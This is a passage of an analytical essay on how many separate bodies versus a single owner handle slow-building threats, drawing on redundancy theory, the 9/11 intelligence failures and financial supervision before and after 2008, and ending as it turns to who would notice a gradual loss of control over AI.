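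The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Nearly all the groups that knew the threshold reached it. Most of the groups that didn't know it gave fewer than 100 tokens, which made disaster certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference as long as the groups knew the threshold.

In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. By the arithmetic above, a player gains by giving a €1 token only if the range is less than about 16 tokens wide. They found a similar divide in how people played. Cooperation often survived when the range was narrow and collapsed when it was wide. In a later experiment, they let players review one another's pledges and contributions, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. Players pledged more, but their contributions hardly changed.

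In these experiments, all players are equally rich, everyone suffers the same loss, and nobody can punish a broken promise. Ostrom's laboratory groups did best when they could talk over many rounds and choose their own fines, so the results don't rule out cooperation under better institutions. But they show that talk alone, which worked well with a known pool, can fail when people are unsure where the danger begins. For Greenland, a 2022 review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold somewhere between 0.8°C and 3°C of warming. Governments can agree on a round number such as 1.5°C, but missing it has no dramatic immediate effect.

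### Which efforts suit many centres

Best-shot efforts suit many centres when nobody knows in advance who will succeed. If ten laboratories each have an independent one in five chance of developing a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent. A single owner that backed one approach could easily choose the wrong one. Somebody still has to fund the laboratories, because each country would rather wait for another's vaccine. When the method is known, as with satellite positioning, one capable supplier is enough.

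Polycentric governance partly suits threats such as climate change, where the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Each decision-making centre can start cutting emissions without the others, and if one refuses, only its share of the cuts is lost, though China's share is vastly larger than Monaco's. Many centres can be expected to make the cuts that save money and to find ways of making others cheaper. For the cuts that remain expensive, they need penalties, payments or trade rules that make contributing worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol shows that they can create these without a world government, at least when the cost is modest.

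Independent parties can coordinate around a threshold if they all believe it lies at the same level. If they can't locate it, they need the same enforceable incentives as when the outcome depends on everyone's combined effort and that effort is expensive. Better measurement helps only if it greatly narrows the range where the threshold could lie.

Polycentric governance is least suited to weakest-link efforts, because any one centre can cause the whole effort to fail. If ten parties each have an independent 95 per cent chance of doing their part, all ten succeed about 60 per cent of the time. With a hundred parties, the figure is less than 1 per cent. Slowing AI development would be a weakest-link effort if one developer that carried on could cause the harm alone. Putting a single body in charge helps only if it can compel or assist the weakest party. The WHO could not compel anyone to help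 eradicate smallpox, and the disease disappeared because richer countries helped poorer ones do something that both wanted.

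## Whether many observers catch a slow change

A campaign to eradicate a disease fails if one country drops out, but a single observer who notices a danger can warn everyone else. In that respect, noticing is a best-shot effort, in which one success is enough, so a system with many centres of decision should be good at it. How good depends on whether the observers tend to miss the same things, and on what happens to evidence too weak to alarm any one of them.

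### The case for overlap

Martin Landau took his defence of duplication in government from engineering. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reprints a passage in which he cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who proved that enough unreliable parts can form a system as reliable as its builder wants. Each spare part costs about as much as the last but cuts the chance of total failure to a fraction of what it was.

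Landau also thought that overlap helps an organisation find its mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that nobody could detect error in an organisation with the fewest possible parts. A lone weather station with a faulty thermometer can report the wrong temperature for years, but if there were a second station nearby, their readings would soon differ.

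The political scientist Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on public transport. *Redundancy in Public Transit*, the study that preceded his book *Parallel Systems* (1985), describes separate bus and rail agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area. The buses had two long strikes and the trains had mechanical faults and labour disputes, but trouble at one agency did not stop the other, so the two together were more reliable than either alone. In Washington, D.C., a single agency ran both. It did better than Bendor expected, mainly because its engineers had chosen a conservative design, though its managers neglected the buses for years while they finished the railway. Three case studies (the third covered rival planners in Minneapolis–St Paul) can't settle much, and passengers notice a bus strike the same morning, so it is a poor model for a slow change.

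Suppose five bodies watch for a slow change, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. If each notices or misses it independently of the others, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 83 per cent.

Now suppose that half of the changes take a form that none of the observers is looking for. To keep each observer's overall rate at 30 per cent, let each notice the other half 60 per cent of the time. At least one of the five then notices 99 per cent of that half (1 − 0.4⁵), but the overall figure falls to about 49 per cent. Adding more observers of the same kind can never raise it above 50 per cent. Testing the observers one at a time would not reveal the blind spot, because each still notices 30 per cent of all changes. Detecting it requires measuring how often they all miss the same change.

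Governments seldom plan overlapping agencies to serve as independent checks. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran attributes much of the duplication in Washington to congressional committees that create programmes to protect their own jurisdiction. More than a dozen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, but that number is a poor measure of how many independent chances there are to catch contaminated food, since several agencies may rely on the same laboratory test.

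Observers can also miss things because they would rather not find them. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003), agencies choose how hard to work and may not share the aims of the politician who gives them the task. A ministry that promotes fishing has little reason to look hard for a decline in fish. An environmental agency with half the ministry's budget may raise the chance of detection more than a second fishing ministry would.

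### Weak evidence in separate hands

More observers also raise more false alarms. If each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. If a real change occurs in one year out of a hundred, the group raises the alarm in about 23 of them, and fewer than 4 per cent of the years with an alarm contain a real change. People who hear that many false alarms may reasonably start ignoring them.

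They could wait until two observers agree. This cuts the false-alarm rate to about 2 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of catching a real change from 83 per cent to 47 per cent.

Adding up the observers' measurements works much better than counting their alarms. Each measurement varies by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. Suppose each of the five observers sees a trend of one standard error and raises the alarm only above 1.64 standard errors, a threshold that chance alone exceeds about 5 per cent of the time. None of them raises it. But someone with all five measurements can add the trends to get a total of 5. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the total grows only to √5, or about 2.24. The combined trend is therefore 5/2.24, or about 2.24 standard errors, which is well above the threshold.

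The gain shrinks if the observers share errors, for instance because they use the same instrument. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the typical error of the total is √15, or 3.87, and the combined trend is only 1.29 times that error. Even an unlimited number of such observers would reach only 1.41, which is below the line that three independent observers would cross.

The table applies this to the observers who each notice a change 30 per cent of the time, assuming their errors follow a bell curve.

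| Arrangement | Chance of catching the change | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One observer | 30% | 5% |
| Five independent observers, any one of whom can raise the alarm | 83% | 23% |
| Five independent observers, two of whom must agree | 47% | 2% |
| One reader with all five independent measurements | 81% | 5% |
| One reader with all five measurements, correlated at 0.5 | 42% | 5% |

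Pooling scattered observations so that somebody can judge them together catches almost as many changes as the five separate alarms and raises far fewer false alarms. But the observers have to send in their measurements. If they share only their conclusions, five agencies could meet, each truthfully say that it had seen nothing alarming, and leave reassured, even if their combined measurements would have shown a change. The same can happen to financial supervisors who each watch one group of banks, or to companies that each log a few AI incidents.

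The engineers who mapped the salt in the West Basin knew what to measure and could express it in one unit. Pooling information is harder when one body holds prices, another holds complaints and a third holds staff records, because someone first has to suspect that the three are related.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

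One is common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an airliner's engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in ten and that the plane can fly on a single engine. It then crashes on 10 per cent of flights with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three, so two engines are safest. Boeing made a similar calculation, with far more reliable engines, when it chose two engines for the 777.

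The equivalent at a nuclear site is a guard who works for the attackers, and every guard the site hires adds to the chance of employing one. But Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that a traitor does less damage to a large force. He wrote that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, while one among twenty would probably make little difference. With a larger force, the site can also make guards work in pairs.

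Sagan's next reason is shirking. Unlike spare engines, people know about each other, and they may take less care when they expect others to catch what they miss. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than a hundred people had reviewed. It crashed that year, apparently because its switches were upside down.

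How much this matters depends on how far effort falls. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Five guards together are then 56 per cent effective, worse than one, and six achieve nothing. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its previous level, which makes five guards about 92 per cent effective. He noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

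Shirking would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of having five observers. If each observer's chance of noticing fell from 30 per cent to 10, at least one would still notice 41 per cent of the time. The five would do worse than a single diligent observer only if each one's chance fell below about 7 per cent.

The last reason is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Sagan interprets the January 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, the second as a backup. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold would make the first ring slow to seal. Their managers had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard.

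Sagan's critics think he overstated these dangers. Yellman (2006) says so directly in *Redundancy in Designs*, and distinguishes failures that spread from one part to another, like an engine fire, from those with a common outside cause, like the cold. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, agree that backups rarely fail independently, but find that adding one still generally lowers the risk. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Common-cause failure made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that worse. Risk-taking did not backfire on its own, but it left the system more exposed to common-cause failure. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, it shows their consequences but not how strong they are in practice.

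Common-cause failure is therefore the most serious of the three for people watching a slow change. It is also hard to measure in advance. Watson and Edwards (1979) reported in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* that engineers generally had difficulty assessing it even for safety equipment, where they could inspect every part. Observers share things that are harder to inspect, such as their training and their idea of what is normal.

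### Baselines that move

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the Challenger disaster differently. Hot gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights, but the shuttle had come home each time. Hackaday's *Books You Should Read Feynman’s Appendix to the Challenger Disaster Report* (2017) summarises the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that NASA treated having flown with a risk before as a reason to accept it again, and that its standards slipped flight by flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) quotes her as saying that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". Investigators reached similar conclusions after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. For years before that, foam had come off the fuel tank and struck shuttles without destroying one.

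A drifting baseline can hide a slow change completely. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year, and scientists raise the alarm when it is 10 per cent below normal. If normal means the stock in the first year, they raise the alarm in year six. If it means the average of the previous three years, the stock is always about 4 per cent below normal, so they never raise the alarm, even though a third of the fish are gone after twenty years.

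In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Some of the oldest had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the youngest had on theirs. A difference that large is unlikely to come only from older fishers remembering their catches as bigger than they were.

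Many observers can miss a slow change for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure. If five bodies all compare this year with the last three, none will report a slow change, and pooling their reports won't help if each reports only the difference from its own recent average. They need old measurements in their original units, which somebody must have kept. Overlap helps if at least one body uses a fixed starting point or has staff who remember earlier conditions.

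### Warnings before September 2001

More than a dozen agencies shared American intelligence work in 2001, and several had warnings about the attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people that September. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up to investigate, traced those warnings in its 2004 report.

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and suggested compiling a list of the schools. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the September 11 attacks. In August agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a man with little flying experience who wanted to train on a Boeing 747 simulator, but the FBI's acting director did not hear of him until after the attacks. The CIA had learned by March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had attended an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia, had flown to Los Angeles,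 and it knew that his companion Khalid al-Mihdhar had an American visa. But it did not have the two men put on the watchlist until late August 2001, and both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

Officials didn't share information partly because rules separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. The Commission found that officials misunderstood these rules and applied them too strictly. Agencies also protected their sources by giving information only to people who needed it, which assumes that someone can know in advance who will need it. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests while no doctor is responsible for the patient. Nobody managed the whole case or had the power to draw on information from anywhere in the government.

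This resembles the five observers who each see a trend below the alarm line, but the Commission did not claim that pooling information would have stopped the attacks. Together, the memo, the arrest and the travel records would have pointed to flying schools and two named men, but not to a date or a target. Officials also had thousands of other leads to consider, which are easy to overlook now that everyone knows which ones mattered. The Commission judged that the most important failure was one of imagination, because leaders did not grasp how grave the threat was. That is closer to a shared blind spot, which pooling information does not correct.

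The case is only a partial test for slow threats. Al-Qaeda grew over a decade, but the plotters were trying to hide their plan and could change their behaviour to avoid notice, which isn't true of rising salt or a shrinking fish stock.

### The reform and Posner's objection

The Commission recommended that agencies share information through a decentralised network, where an analyst in one agency could search the files of others. It also recommended a national intelligence director over all the agencies, and a national centre that would both analyse terrorism and plan operations against it. Agencies could pool information through the network without a common superior, whereas the director and the centre are steps towards a single owner.

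Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. It created a Director of National Intelligence, gave the National Counterterrorism Center a basis in law and ordered the government to build a system for sharing information about terrorism. The director got more influence over budgets than the head of the CIA had had. But the Pentagon kept its own large intelligence agencies and the law protected the authority of department heads, so the director coordinated intelligence work without owning it.

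Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had attacked the plan that August in a review of the Commission's report, and he developed his case in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). He thought the Commission's own history of the attacks did not support its remedy. He argued that the warnings had not been combined because there was too much information to put in one place, because sharing secrets exposes them to spies, and because agencies hoard what they know. A director would change none of this. Centralising, he expected, would add a layer between analysts and the president and reduce competition between agencies. The president would also receive fewer interpretations of ambiguous evidence, and agencies would seriously study fewer threats.

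In October 2002, American intelligence agencies combined their views on Iraq's weapons in a single estimate, which wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Its claim about mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had not interviewed. Several agencies agreed with the claim, but their judgments were almost perfectly correlated because they relied mostly on him. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge experts, doubted that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The State Department's small intelligence bureau also dissented on the nuclear programme. These independent doubts were right, but most of the agencies overruled them, so they did not change the estimate's conclusions.

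Posner was also right to worry about secrecy. The State Department had made its diplomatic cables available on a shared military network, partly in response to the failures of 2001. In 2010 an army intelligence analyst, Chelsea Manning, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department cut the connection that year. Each person given access to a shared store adds to the risk that all of it will leak, just as an extra engine adds to the risk of fire.

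His case is weaker against pooling information itself. The information about al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar was specific, and sending two names to a watchlist doesn't require a vast database or a new director. Agencies can share evidence and still compete in interpreting it, unless they have to agree on one interpretation before anyone outside sees the evidence.

Overlap also grew after 2001, despite the reform. Doran describes a "bewildering amount" of fragmentation and duplication in American counter-terrorism, citing the Washington Post, which counted 1,271 government organisations in the field in 2010. Analysts were publishing about 50,000 reports a year, more than anyone could read.

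On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria five weeks earlier, and other agencies had fragments of information about a Nigerian preparing an attack. A White House review found that analysts at both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to all of this information. The government had deliberately given both the job of connecting such fragments, so that one might catch what the other missed, but neither connected them. The review attributed this partly to nobody being responsible for pursuing the lead. In 2010 the centre set up a group to follow leads that might otherwise go unpursued and pass them to the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, which kept their own powers to act.

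## Slow financial risk before and after 2008

The growth of debt before the financial crisis of 2008 was publicly visible. Statistical offices published the figures every quarter, and supervisors had a legal right to inspect banks' books. The danger grew for about a decade and fell partly within the mandates of central banks, finance ministries and the regulators of banks, insurers and securities firms. Finance is therefore the closest thing there is to a test of how separate bodies deal with a slow threat. Since 2008 governments have also tried several arrangements between a single owner and many unconnected centres.

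### Sound banks in a fragile system

Systemic risk is the danger that so many financial firms fail or stop lending at once that the whole economy suffers. It can rise even while every bank becomes safer.

Suppose ten banks each lend in a different region. Each region has an independent 10 per cent chance of a slump in any year. A slump costs the local bank 10, and a bank fails if it loses more than 3.5. Each bank then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but all ten almost never fail together. Now suppose the banks sell one another shares in their loans until each holds a tenth of every region's. A slump now costs each bank only 1, so a bank fails only if four or more regions slump in the same year. The chance of that is about 1.3 per cent.

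The ten banks now hold the same loans, so if one fails they all do. The chance of losing every bank in one year has risen from practically nothing to 1.3 per cent, and it is higher still if the slumps aren't independent, for instance because house prices fall nationwide. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would miss this and report a great improvement.

Banks can also harm one another through prices. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 4 (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) holds assets worth 25 times its capital. If those assets lose 1 per cent of their value, its capital falls to 3 and the ratio rises to 33. To get back to 25, the bank has to sell assets worth 24. One bank can easily find buyers, but if all banks sell at once, prices fall further and each has to sell more. As with Hardin's herders, what is sensible for each bank harms them all.

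In the years before 2008, banks packaged mortgages and other loans into securities and sold them on. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote in April 2006 that spreading risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient. *The Turner Review* (2009), which Adair Turner wrote as chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), reprints the passage as an example of a widely held but mistaken belief. The IMF had also warned that credit was growing too fast in several countries, but the governments of the richest ones often ignored its warnings.

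Turner traces the growth of credit partly to high savings in China and other countries, which pushed down interest rates elsewhere. A pension fund that could once earn 3.5 per cent above inflation without risk could earn only 1.5 per cent by 2009, so it was eager to buy anything that seemed to offer slightly more. No bank supervisor was responsible for Chinese savings, and finance ministries did not check what pension funds bought.

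### Four countries before the crisis

The United States had the most supervisors. Each state had its own regulators, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Work of the Commission* lists nine federal bodies whose actions the commission examined. Congress set up the commission in 2009 to find the causes of the crisis. In 2011 it concluded that the crisis was avoidable and found widespread failures of regulation.

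Some of these failures fit the case against having many bodies. According to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, the Commission described gaps in the oversight of derivatives and non-bank lenders, and complained that firms could choose their regulator in "a race to the weakest supervisor". In March 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, which became the largest bank failure in American history. The federal deposit insurer, which was also watching the bank and would have to pay if it failed, wanted to examine its loan files, but the office resisted.

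Other American failures had little to do with a missing owner. From 1994 the Federal Reserve, the central bank, could ban abusive mortgages by any lender, whoever supervised it, but it used this power sparingly until July 2008. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator all opposed her, and in 2000 Congress took most of these contracts out of the regulators' jurisdiction. Supporters of overlap would expect one of the many agencies to notice the problem, and the commission did, but it was too weak to act on it.

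Only the Commission's Democratic members supported its findings, according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. Three of the Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, argued that the majority had focused too narrowly on American regulation. Countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. This objection is strong because one country's experience can't show whether its many supervisors were to blame.

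The United Kingdom had a single supervisor, the FSA, for banks, insurers and securities firms. The Bank of England was responsible for financial stability, and the Treasury for the law. Yet in September 2007 Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century, and a year later the government had to rescue several much larger banks.

Turner found that the Bank of England had concentrated on its inflation target and that its good analysis of financial risks led to no action. The FSA had concentrated on individual firms. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, called the problem "underlap". CMS Law-Now's *The revolution in bank regulation* (2009) reports that both bodies said they had no legal duty to protect the system as a whole. Britain's division of labour left a gap, as the case for residual responsibility predicts.

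But a clear duty might not have been enough. The FSA admitted in its review that its staff worked from a belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers are the best judges of its risks, so they could have watched the whole system and seen nothing wrong. The FSA also had an interest in what the review concluded, and CMS Law-Now thought Turner was plainly seeking a larger role for the FSA.

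Canada had one federal supervisor for banks and insurers, separate from the central bank, and none of its banks failed. Turner suggests that two rules mattered more than who did the supervising. One limited how much banks could hold in assets for each dollar of capital. The other required insurance on any mortgage with a deposit of less than 20 per cent. Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, made up about 2.5 per cent of the Canadian mortgage market, compared with around 20 per cent of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006. But the provinces regulated securities, and a market of about C$32 billion in short-term debt, which had grown with little supervision, froze in August 2007. The government later bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages so that banks could keep lending.

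Australia made one agency responsible for the safety of banks and insurers and another responsible for how they treated customers. Both met regularly with the central bank and the Treasury in a council that had no legal powers. The safety agency had become much tougher after HIH, a large insurer, collapsed in 2001. Australia also had some luck, because its banks made good profits at home and China kept buying its iron ore. In October 2008 the government guaranteed the banks' deposits and borrowing.

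| Country | Who supervised the safety of banks | Who looked at the whole system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Several federal agencies and the states | Nobody with a clear duty | Hundreds of failures and large rescues |
| United Kingdom | One agency for all of finance | The central bank and the supervisor each left action to the other | Several large rescues |
| Canada | One agency for banks and insurers | The supervisor, central bank, finance ministry and deposit insurer met in a committee | No bank failed |
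| Australia | One agency for banks and insurers | The two regulators, central bank and Treasury met in a council | No major bank failed |

### Whether the number of bodies mattered

Turner concluded that a country's success in the crisis had no clear relation to how it divided up supervision or how closely it supervised. A single American agency had more than thirty staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank, while a large British bank had no permanent examiners, and both systems failed. Turner also counted Spain as a relative success, but in 2012 it had to borrow about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue its banks.

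Four or five countries are too few to settle the question, but a larger comparison points the same way. Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, found that economies that had reformed their supervision since the 1990s had been less resilient. The published version, Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, uses data on supervision in 102 countries. According to Bocconi University's summary, *Financial supervision and central banking improvements which backfired*, countries that had unified their supervision did worse, and so did those whose supervisors were better governed. Eleven of the 15 countries whose supervisors scored highest for independence and accountability suffered severely, according to VoxEU's *Should Europe reconsider its supervisory governance*.

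Countries with single supervisors may have done worse because many of them were rich and had large financial sectors, which left them most exposed to bad mortgages. Such countries also tended to have better public administration, which the same study linked to worse outcomes, even though competent officials are unlikely to have caused bank failures. The study therefore doesn't show that single supervisors cause crises, but it does make it hard to argue that one supervisor would have prevented this crisis.

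The Canadian rules suggest that limiting borrowing is another way to deal with a slow threat. A limit works even when nobody has noticed a bubble, and it works the same whether one agency enforces it or five do.

### Three committees

After the crisis, most governments kept their supervisors and added a committee to watch the whole financial system. The three best-known committees have very different powers.

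The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and eight other federal agencies. The law that created the council also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision but left most of the other regulators in place. The council can place a large firm that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, and it can recommend that its member agencies make changes. It put four firms under supervision in 2013 and 2014, but by 2018 it had released three of them and a court had overturned its decision on the fourth.

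Three American banks failed in 2023. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, they held $548 billion in assets, compared with $526 billion, after inflation, for the 25 banks that failed in 2008. As a share of all bank assets, the 2023 failures were somewhat smaller. Silicon Valley Bank, the first to fail, had published its losses on long-term bonds, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to correct them quickly. Pooling information could have done little, since the supervisors already had what they needed. In December 2025 the council's chair, Scott Bessent, said it would give more weight to economic growth and look for rules that were too burdensome.

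The European Systemic Risk Board, which began work in 2011, has dozens of members, mostly central bankers and supervisors. It can issue warnings and recommendations to governments and regulators, but not orders. The recipient of a recommendation must comply or explain why not, and the board can embarrass a government that ignores it. In 2019, for example, it publicly warned Germany about rising house prices. German regulators announced higher capital requirements in January 2022, when the boom was nearly over.

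Turner proposed three ways to close the British gap. The Bank of England could send its analysis to the FSA and require a reply, order the FSA to act, or decide with it in a joint committee. He leaned towards the joint committee. In 2013 Parliament abolished the FSA, moved the supervision of banks into the Bank, and gave the supervision of financial firms' conduct to a separate authority. It put the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which includes outside members, over both regulators. The committee can direct them on certain matters, such as how much banks may lend on a house. On others it can make recommendations, and the regulators must comply or explain why they haven't.

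The committee comes close to being a single owner of financial stability, since it has the mandate, the information and some authority, and it answers to Parliament. But it does not supervise banks, and it can issue directions only on a short list of measures that Parliament has approved. In December 2025 it lowered its estimate of the capital that British banks need from about 14 to about 13 per cent of their risk-weighted assets.

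### Which committees act

Researchers can use the countercyclical capital buffer to compare these arrangements. Authorities require banks to build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in bad ones. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and must hold capital of at least 10 per cent. If it has capital of 10 and loses 2, its remaining 8 supports loans of only 80, so it has to cut its lending just when borrowers most need it. If the authorities had required 12 per cent beforehand, the bank would still have 10 after the loss. They could then lower the requirement to 10 per cent, and the bank could keep lending.

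Raising the buffer is unpopular because it costs banks money during a boom and nobody can later prove that it prevented anything. A body that raises it is acting before there is an emergency, as a slow threat requires.

Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, asked whether a committee's powers and membership affect this decision. Of the 58 countries they studied, 12 had a financial stability committee before the crisis and 47 had one by 2017. They checked whether each committee had a legal basis, a chair, a voting procedure and a way to make others act. Only 13 had all four, and only two of those, in Britain and France, could set the buffer themselves. The rest relied on formal recommendations or demands to comply or explain. Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability* describes earlier work in which the same two economists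 concluded that governments had designed these committees more to share information than to act.

By 2019, 14 countries had raised the buffer above zero. Edge and Liang estimated how likely a country was to have done so in a given year, holding credit growth, economic growth, the cost of its last crisis and other conditions at their averages.

| Arrangement | Chance that the buffer was above zero |
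|---|---|
| Strongest committees, average size | 21% |
| Weakest committees, average size | 7% |
| Strongest committees with two member agencies | 50% |
| Strongest committees with five member agencies | 12% |
| Weakest committees with two member agencies | 18% |
| Weakest committees with five member agencies | 3% |

Strong committees also responded more to the danger. When credit grew unusually fast for two years, the chance of a response rose from 21 to 50 per cent with a strong committee, but only from 7 to 18 per cent with a weak one.

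Countries whose committees had two or three agencies were more likely to use the buffer than countries that left the task to a single agency, but those with four or more agencies were less likely to use it. Of the 47 committees, 29 were that large. A committee whose members have to agree can apparently do worse than no committee. Edge and Liang suggest that some governments created committees mainly to show angry voters that they were doing something.

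Who set the buffer mattered even more. The chance was 45 to 50 per cent where the committee or the finance ministry set the buffer, or where the committee formally advised on it, and under 20 per cent where the central bank or the bank regulator set it. Edge and Liang think that a body with a new task has to set up a regular procedure for judging the risk, whereas an existing regulator may fit the task into its existing work. They found no such advantage for strong committees in setting the extra capital that the largest banks must hold, which is more of a one-off decision under detailed international rules.

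These findings rest on 14 countries that used the buffer and 13 with strong committees. Without Britain and France, the effect of a strong committee is smaller and barely distinguishable from chance. A government determined to avoid another crisis may also create a strong committee and raise the buffer, in which case the committee isn't the cause. Edge and Liang allow for this by including the cost of each country's crisis, but determination is hard to measure. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), again finds that committees with voting and tools make a difference. Its abstract doesn't include the finding about size, so that finding deserves less weight.

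A country's use of the buffer also does not show that it was right to use it, and Edge and Liang take no position on that question. The United States kept its buffer at zero through 2025, and its banks came through the Covid-19 pandemic with the help of enormous public spending.

### Preparing without a warning

Authorities have since become less confident that they can detect growing risks early. They originally planned to keep the buffer at zero until risks grew. Under international guidance, countries were to monitor how far the ratio of credit to national income had risen above its long-term trend. Edge and Liang found that this measure did not predict which countries raised the buffer. The boom before 2008 had raised the trend so much that later credit growth looked modest by comparison, the same moving baseline problem that fisheries scientists describe.

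Some countries now require a buffer in normal times as well. In December 2019 the Bank of England's committee raised the rate it expected to set in ordinary conditions from about 1 to about 2 per cent, according to the UK government's *Record of Governor and Chancellor meeting on December 2019 FSR*. The higher rate was due to start a year later, but the pandemic came first and the committee cut the buffer instead, as Bailey (2020) told the chancellor in *Response to the FPC remit letter 2020*. The rate reached 2 per cent in 2023.

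Most countries still kept the buffer at zero by default in 2020, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020). Australia has had a default of 1 per cent since 2023. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022) cites the pandemic as a reminder that shocks from outside finance are unpredictable. A bank with spare capital could absorb the losses even though financial supervisors had no reason to expect a virus.

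### How far the comparison with AI goes

The supermarket chain, the benefits agency and the army that come to rely on AI resemble the ten banks in some ways. Each can show that its own system works well, and an inspector who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong. If they all buy from the same few developers, they share any faults in those developers' systems. Restraint costs money now, and people may never see the harm it prevents, so it needs defenders when things are going well. Rules that cover only some organisations may push risky activity towards others, as lending moved from banks to more lightly regulated firms.

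The differences mostly make AI harder to supervise. Supervisors in Ottawa and London calculate a bank's capital in much the same way, but there is no agreed measure of how easily an agency could go back to having people make its decisions. Banks also need a licence, so the supervisor knows which banks exist, can demand their records and can close them. A supermarket doesn't need a licence to let an AI system set its prices. In much of the economy, a committee modelled on the Bank of England's would have no regulators to direct.

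A benefits agency is also harder to rescue than a bank. Governments were able to stop the panic of 2008 within weeks by guaranteeing deposits and lending to banks, because a central bank can create money as fast as it needs to. An agency that has lost its caseworkers would need years to train new ones.

Regulators also had a long history of financial crises to learn from. Australia's supervisor became strict after HIH collapsed. In Edge and Liang's sample, 38 per cent of countries had a banking crisis that began in 2007 or 2008, and those with the costliest crises were more likely to raise the buffer afterwards. Governments set up most of the committees after 2008, so even with good figures and licensed firms, they mostly waited for a disaster before giving anyone the job of watching the whole system.

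## Who would notice a gradual loss of control over AI

Unlike bank supervisors, most of the bodies that watch AI companies in late 2026 see only what the companies agree to show them. The few legal rights to see more are new and mainly cover models already released.

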